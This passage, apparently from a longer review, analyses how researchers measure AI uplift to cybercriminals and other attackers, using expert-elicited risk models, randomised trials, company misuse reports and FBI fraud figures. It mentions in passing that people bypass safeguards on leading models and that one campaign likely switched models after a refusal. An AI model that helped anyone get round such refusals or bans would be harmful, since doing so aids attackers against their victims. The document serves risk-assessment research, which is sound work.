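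Some human experts disagreed, suggesting that AI could find more damaging data, help gangs negotiate in English, or make it easier to threaten hospitals with harm to their patients. All of this is prediction, not measurement, although the low payment rates in Coveware's cases also suggest that victims limit gangs' income by not paying.

A lower payment rate reduces a gang's income by a much larger percentage than it reduces the harm estimated by this equation. If 20% of victims paid instead of 30%, a gang's income from ransoms would fall by a third. The harm per attack would fall by only 7%, from $815,000 to $760,000, because recovery costs would stay the same. A gang that lost a third of its income might well attack less often or give up, but the model would still hold its attempts at 200 a year.

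The experts also discussed obstacles that AI can't remove for newcomers. LockBit, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. A gang also needs a name that victims recognise as a credible threat.

### Nine experts and five imitations

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's own article about the project, the work on it cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

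Nine experts who happened to accept an invitation are a weak basis for estimating anything so uncertain, and some of their answers were odd. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI capability.

On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so halving the estimates for both the number of gangs and the attempts per gang cuts the expected harm to a quarter. The human experts' estimate of the uplift in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

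The other eight scenarios rely entirely on the simulated experts, so their uplift estimates may be too low. This assumes the human experts were closer to the truth, which nobody has tested. The simulated experts' estimates were also sometimes inconsistent. In the table, their estimate of the chance of running malicious code falls slightly when AI gets better, even though the more capable AI can do everything the weaker one can.

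### Hacking puzzles as evidence about crime

Neither benchmark resembles a whole criminal operation. SaferAI used Cybench to estimate the share of victims who pay a ransom because some of Cybench's puzzles involve cryptography, but acknowledged that neither benchmark was ideal for ransom negotiations. Neither tests social engineering, although the largest uplift was for phishing.

SaferAI also had to turn each score into a single level of difficulty. The best agent on BountyBench had found five of 47 flaws, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. These ranks add up to 113. SaferAI treated the agent as able to find the 14 easiest flaws, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including the 15th would exceed 113. The simulated experts therefore had to imagine an AI that could find 12 flaws the real agent had missed but not the three hardest flaws it had found.

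Attackers use AI for far more than these benchmarks cover. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Together, they had used AI for all 14 of MITRE's categories of attack steps and for 482 specific methods. The analysis included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so they may not be typical. The counts also don't measure how much AI helped the attackers.

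The late-2025 scores are also out of date. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and leading models solved about 20% in early 2025 and 55% that autumn. The BountyBench score was already too low when SaferAI used it, because the benchmark's leaderboard didn't include newer models. SaferAI's study predates Claude Mythos Preview, which did far better than earlier models in the Firefox experiment.

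That experiment suggests that SaferAI's estimates for saturated benchmarks are a better guide to current AI than its late-2025 estimates, though it used other tasks and so doesn't prove that AI has saturated either benchmark. For small-firm ransomware, the most likely loss is $196 million a year in the saturated-benchmark estimate, compared with $103 million in the late-2025 one.

A benchmark can't measure further progress once AI solves every task in it. SaferAI's models would then give the same expected loss for two AI systems even if one were far better at real attacks. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI agrees that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of its approach. SaferAI plans to add tests on simulated networks and evidence from real incidents.

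### Defenders and attackers who react

SaferAI assumes that defences stay the same as AI improves, because it considers attackers likely to adopt AI faster. This assumption could greatly affect the results, since small defensive gains also multiply across the steps of an attack. If better security reduced the attacker's chance of success at each of five steps by a tenth, the overall probability of success would fall by 41%. In the invented example above, harm would then rise by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.6.

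The estimates also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI. SaferAI could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets such access, but left this step out because people can still bypass the safeguards on leading models.

A commenter on SaferAI's article objected that the number of attacks could jump once an attack became very profitable, and that defenders would then spend more to stop it. The commenter suspected that asking experts directly for the total damage would give better answers, because the experts could account for these reactions. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that separate estimates show where experts disagree. Linking the factors would also require more estimates, which the experts might get wrong.

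SaferAI's models are more useful for identifying which attack steps matter than for predicting losses. For example, breaking in was the second-largest obstacle for ransomware gangs both without AI and with late-2025 AI. With an AI that saturates both benchmarks, gaining privileges and spreading through the network become harder relative to breaking in. A defender could use that result even if the dollar figures were wrong. SaferAI had not yet checked its models against real incidents, and it advises against using the numbers directly for decisions.

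### One bottleneck and a rare disaster

SaferAI also acknowledges that its method may miss rare catastrophes, because experts struggle to judge how large and how likely extreme losses are. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the research organisation GovAI, focuses on one such case, worms that spread by themselves and destroy data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017.

GovAI's model divides risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. The main bottleneck is developing an "elite exploit", GovAI's term for one that needs no user action, gives the attacker extensive control and works on widely used software. GovAI asked cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters what would happen if AI allowed a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop such exploits. Their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion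 or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

The survey was a small pilot, and its results assume an ability that AI may not yet have, since Mythos Preview failed to break into Linux remotely. If AI acquires this ability, the usual limits on criminals would offer less protection, because someone who wants to destroy data needs neither money mules nor a victim willing to pay. But because the attack doesn't collect payment, a profit-seeking criminal has little motive to release a worm like this, so its likelihood depends heavily on whether an attacker is willing to do so.

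### Measuring attackers' costs

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that the main risk is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to take a lot of time, money or expertise. They want to track the cost of carrying out a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

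The researchers analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of zero-days. For each type, they looked for the hardest stages, using records of real incidents and experts' estimates of relative costs. The next step is to test whether AI makes those stages faster, more reliable, easier to repeat or possible for less skilled people.

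This focuses attention on the most expensive stages, where AI could save attackers the most.

Rodriguez and colleagues tried the method on Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 unpublished hacking challenges. The model solved 11 of them, including one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded at 40% of tasks that involved avoiding detection, but only 6% of those that involved exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that AI mainly increased attackers' speed and scale.

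Mythos Preview's exploits show that the exploitation result went out of date within about a year, so a list of the stages where AI helps most needs frequent updating. The published results also consist only of solve rates and a chart of potential savings, with no figures in dollars or hours. Solving a challenge shows AI can do a task, but the saving depends on how much money or time the same task would take with people and existing tools.

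A cost framework is closer to how criminals make decisions, while SaferAI's equation is closer to what governments and victims care about. Neither shows how many more attacks would follow from a given fall in cost. If the cost of an attempt halved, gangs limited by labour might attack twice as often, while gangs limited by how much money they can launder might not attack more at all. The DeepMind framework would miss the laundering limit, because its stages end when the attacker controls the victim's systems or data.

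### What company thresholds measure

AI companies' safety frameworks generally set thresholds based on what AI can do, rather than on costs or expected harm, and require safeguards once a model crosses them. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* bases this description on an analysis of 12 published frameworks. Its example is an OpenAI threshold for biological and chemical weapons, not cyberattacks. A model crosses that threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021.

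That definition of uplift has a clear baseline, but it doesn't specify how much additional harm would be too much. SaferAI objects that companies can reinterpret such wording when it becomes inconvenient. It also argues that a company can't show its safeguards are sufficient without estimating the harm.

Industry guidance for cyber risks comes somewhat closer to attacker economics. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to look for bottlenecks in attacks where AI could provide meaningful uplift, and to estimate the impact of each scenario. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) added that companies must also consider how much their models help defenders, which a threshold based only on attackers' abilities would leave out.

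Thresholds based on expected losses are still at the proposal stage. The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes two main proposals for modelling AI risks. One is SaferAI's method, and the other uses a network of linked probabilities to set risk thresholds.

SaferAI cites nuclear safety as a precedent. In 1975, the US nuclear regulator published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents, and in 1979 it partly rejected the findings after heavy criticism. It still later set a limit of less than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Cybercrime may be harder to model this way because attackers, unlike reactor parts, change their methods in response to defences.

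GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* considers how large an increase in cybercrime companies should treat as unacceptable, for instance 10%. In SaferAI's scenario of ransomware attacks on small firms, a 10% increase would be about $10 million a year. The model couldn't reliably detect such a small change, because its loss estimates for late-2025 AI range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. A tenfold increase would be easier to detect, but by then these firms would be losing about $900 million more a year.

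## Measuring uplift with trials, incident reports and loss figures

SaferAI's loss estimates depend mostly on what experts expect AI to do for attackers. Researchers can check those expectations by giving AI to some people and not to others, by studying the misuse that AI companies catch, or by adding up what victims lose. These methods measure different things, and none has yet shown how many attacks AI has caused.

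### What attackers could already do

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines the marginal risk of open models, which anyone can download and run, as the risk they add compared with a baseline of closed models, web search or other existing technology. A model that gives accurate information about a dangerous subject adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

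The framework has six steps. The analyst first identifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then describes how much risk exists without open models and how well current defences work. The fourth step is to look for evidence that open models add risk. The last two are to assess how easily defenders could respond and to state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

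Kapoor and colleagues used the framework to assess seven studies of different kinds of misuse. They judged six incomplete because those studies could not by themselves show an increase in risk, but did not claim that the six were wrong. In their own analysis, open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws but a lot in the creation of fake sexual images of real people, which used to take some skill with Photoshop. The judgement about software flaws needs redoing, because it dates from early 2024, long before models found hundreds of flaws in Firefox.

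Analysts can also disagree just because they chose different baselines. Suppose 10% of beginners can complete an attack with a search engine, 14% with the best closed model and 15% with a new open model. AI as a whole has added five percentage points, but the release of the open model added only one. But if account bans and refusals keep most attackers from using the closed model, the open model added nearly all five. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

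### People attempting attacks with and without AI

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the AI. The two groups should then be similar in skill and motivation, so if their success rates differ by more than luck would explain, the AI must be the cause.

The research institute RAND ran such a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that 157 people attempted three multi-step practice attacks. Half could use leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

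Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but that does not show that AI had no effect. Suppose each group had 40 novices, and 20% completed the attack without AI and 38% with it. (These figures are invented, except for the 18-point gap.) The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from slightly below zero to about 37 points. A trial of this size can miss an effect that would matter a great deal if thousands of people attempted the attack.

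AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. This comparison is even less reliable because it leaves out everyone who failed, and AI may have changed who finished. Refusals held some people back. Half of the participants with AI met at least one, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

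The trial was out of date almost as soon as RAND published it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas the human participants had been given eight hours. The prompts required no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

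The second test had no control group, but the first trial provides a baseline. In that trial, people with web access or a 2025 chatbot almost never solved the harder challenges, so luck can't explain the change. The first trial measured how much a chatbot improves a person's work, while the second test measured what a person can get done by installing an agent and leaving it to work.

Agents have since improved further. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network the AI Security Institute had built. RAND's challenges had no defenders who could notice an intruder and respond, and Sperisen and colleagues think future tests need them.

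Comparisons without randomisation are cheaper but much harder to interpret. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams did better with AI and less-skilled teams did worse, roughly the reverse of RAND's pattern. AI may have hindered the beginners, but it is also possible that beginners turned to AI because they were struggling, and that the expert teams using agents were already better than other expert teams.

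### Novices in a biology laboratory

All of that work happens on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI also helps with work that people do by hand. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

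Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but with so few successes the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could be large in either direction. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

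A pooled analysis of all the tasks, added afterwards by the researchers, suggests a modest benefit. Success on a typical task is an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Many people had expected more, because AI was already doing so well on written tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, notes that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. On computer-based biology tasks, novices do gain a lot. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI. (The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times.)

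Hands-on skill plausibly explains the difference. Participants with AI tended to get further into the laboratory tasks than the others, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

The trial's result probably reflects wrong advice from the models as well as the difficulty of learning hands-on work from text. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, including on steps that needed no manual skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift even if hands-on work is as hard to learn from text as before.

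### Attackers who need to succeed only once

Someone who wants to kill people, like someone who releases a worm to destroy data, doesn't need to make money from the attack. Their average return can be far below their costs, and a single success may be all they want.

If N people each have a chance p of succeeding, and their attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

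If 100 people each have a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%. If AI made each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it would rise to 13%. The lowest and highest values in the laboratory trial's range would give 7% and 23%. The trial measured separate tasks rather than whole attacks, so these figures only illustrate how an uncertain uplift affects the chance of a rare disaster.

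For a common fraud, a 1.4-fold rise in success would increase losses by roughly 40%. Banks would notice and could respond before the next year's losses. For a rare disaster, the same rise might not show up in the data until an attack succeeded. AI might also raise N by persuading people that an attack is within their reach.

Attackers who aren't trying to make a profit still need skill and materials, and they can still get caught. But evidence that AI has done little for criminals' profits doesn't show that the risk from these attackers is low.

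### How a complaint gets the AI label

Fraud is at least recorded, and the most widely quoted figure comes from the FBI, which put losses in AI-related complaints at $893 million in 2025, including $632 million from investment fraud. The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so the total can include cases where nobody has established that the criminal used AI or that the fraud would have failed without it.

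News coverage has often treated the label as more reliable than it is. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud. SecureWorld's *FBI* calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling" because the label covers only what victims recognised and reported.

Losses involving AI are probably above $893 million because victims miss a lot of AI use, as SecureWorld says and the FBI also notes about investment fraud. But the figure is a guaranteed minimum only if every complaint labelled as AI-related really involved AI. A victim of a fake fund that promised profits from AI trading software would probably mention AI, even if people had written every message.

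| Measure | Amount | Share of all losses reported to the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud with the AI label, 2025 | $632 million | 3.0% |
| All complaints with the AI label, 2025 | $893 million | 4.3% |
| All losses reported to the FBI, 2025 | $20.9 billion | 100% |
| GovAI's estimate of yearly cybercrime damage worldwide | $500 billion | – |

The AI figures are rough in other ways too. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime adds up to only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-labelled complaints, and to $799 million of the losses. Investment complaints with the label had an average loss of about $145,000, compared with $117,000 for those without it. AI may make these scams more lucrative, but people who lose more may also write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

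The FBI introduced the label in 2025, so there is no trend to examine yet. Total reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if AI caused every labelled loss and none of these losses had existed the year before, they would account for only about a fifth of that rise.

GovAI's worldwide figure differs from the FBI's in both scope and method. It totals about $500 billion, made up of $200 billion in direct losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion in additional spending on defence. GovAI derived the losses from surveys of victims, which also reach people who never complain to the police, and scaled them up from the UK and the United States to the rest of the world. The 90% confidence interval for the total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

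GovAI says a 20% increase on $500 billion, or $100 billion, would reach the level of damage at which some AI companies would consider further safeguards. It also says the data are too incomplete to directly detect incremental increases from AI. Inaccurate totals can still reveal a trend if they are wrong by the same proportion every year, but the error in cybercrime totals varies because victims' willingness to report and the definitions of the crimes keep changing.

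### Losses involving AI and losses caused by AI

Imagine a country where fraudsters would steal $100 million a year without AI. They now use AI in frauds that take $60 million. The harm that AI causes depends on what would have happened to those victims, and to everyone else, without it:

| What AI does | Losses involving AI | Other losses | Total | Losses caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces hand-written scripts in existing frauds | $60 million | $40 million | $100 million | $0 |
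| Replaces some frauds and adds others | $60 million | $60 million | $120 million | $20 million |
| Adds entirely new frauds | $60 million | $100 million | $160 million | $60 million |

If police recorded AI use perfectly, they would report $60 million in every case. If victims recognised the AI only a third of the time, police would report $20 million, which would match the losses caused by AI in the second row by coincidence.

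If frauds that use AI take u times as much as the same criminals would otherwise have stolen, AI caused a share 1 − 1/u of the losses in those frauds. Suppose AI was involved in every complaint with the FBI's AI label. If it raised the criminals' takings by a quarter, it caused about $179 million of the $893 million in reported losses. If it only saved them labour, it caused none of the losses. Scams with visible links to AI vendors take 4.5 times as much as those without, and setting u to 4.5 would give $695 million, but that difference probably comes mostly from the size of the operations.

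THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarises research released around the Black Hat security conference in August. The research found that AI was making attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the methods defenders already face. If so, the case in the last row of the table is the least likely, since criminals would have carried out many of these familiar attacks anyway.

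### The incidents that companies catch

AI companies can see an attacker's conversations with their models, which victims and the police usually can't. Anthropic had these records, so it could describe which tasks Claude did for the criminal who attacked 17 organisations. A case like this is good evidence that an attack is possible but poor evidence of how common such attacks are, because it becomes public only if the company notices the attacker and decides to publish. Such cases, like OpenAI's reports on influence operations, also miss most use of open models, because developers of those models don't by default see what people do with them, as Kapoor and colleagues point out.

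*A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who breached 14 companies with AI agents and left "a few gaping holes in his work". Most criminals who use AI may be this careless, or the careless ones may just be caught more often. If a company catches half of 100 careless users and a tenth of 100 careful ones, 50 of its 60 cases will involve careless users, even though the two groups are the same size.

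Selective publication can create the opposite bias. A company that finds 60 cases and writes about only the five most alarming will make its typical criminal user look more capable than they are. A reader who doesn't know how the company chose its cases can't tell which bias is larger.

Reports of successful attacks also tend to omit the number of targets tried. Breaching 14 companies would be remarkable if the beginner had tried 20, but much less so if his agents had tried 20,000. The 14 breaches would also be far better evidence of uplift if they followed a year of failed break-ins without AI. Otherwise, free hacking tools might have been enough to breach companies with weak defences.

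Aguirre and colleagues want AI companies and security analysts to build a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. The database would be more useful if it included failed attacks and similar attacks made without AI. Without these, nobody could separate the effect of AI from differences between the criminals who choose to use it and those who don't.

### Data that would identify uplift

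The most useful data on costs would be the hours and money that a criminal group spends on each completed fraud, before and after it adopts AI. Such detailed records sometimes leak, as the pharmacy programmes' databases did. GovAI suggests watching for changes in the labour market of fraud operations, AI-generated code in malware, and talk of AI on criminal forums. The labour market changes come closest to measuring costs, while the other two mainly show how many criminals have adopted AI.

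Phone companies and social platforms see whom a gang contacts, and banks see who pays, so they would have to combine their records to measure conversion rates. Suppose a gang used to send a million messages and receive 100 payments. If it now sends two million and receives 200, it is reaching more people but is no more persuasive. If it still sends a million but receives 200 payments, its messages or conversations have improved, or it has found a better list of targets.

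To rule out such alternatives, researchers need a comparison group. Suppose gangs that adopt AI go from making $100,000 a month to $150,000, while similar gangs without it go from $100,000 to $110,000. The simplest estimate is that AI added $40,000 a month to each adopter's income. That estimate would be more reliable if something other than the gangs' own plans determined which of them had AI, and account bans might do that. If a company bans one gang and the gang's income holds up as well as that of similar gangs, either the AI was adding little or the gang found another model, as the Chinese campaign against Takaichi may have done after ChatGPT refused to help.

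Even a well-chosen comparison group can mislead if the gangs compete for the same victims. In this example, gangs of both kinds might each have reached $130,000 without AI. The adopters would then have gained $20,000 each by taking victims from the others, and if there were equal numbers of both kinds, total losses would not have changed. To detect this, researchers would have to measure losses across the whole market, including thefts by gangs that still use the old methods.
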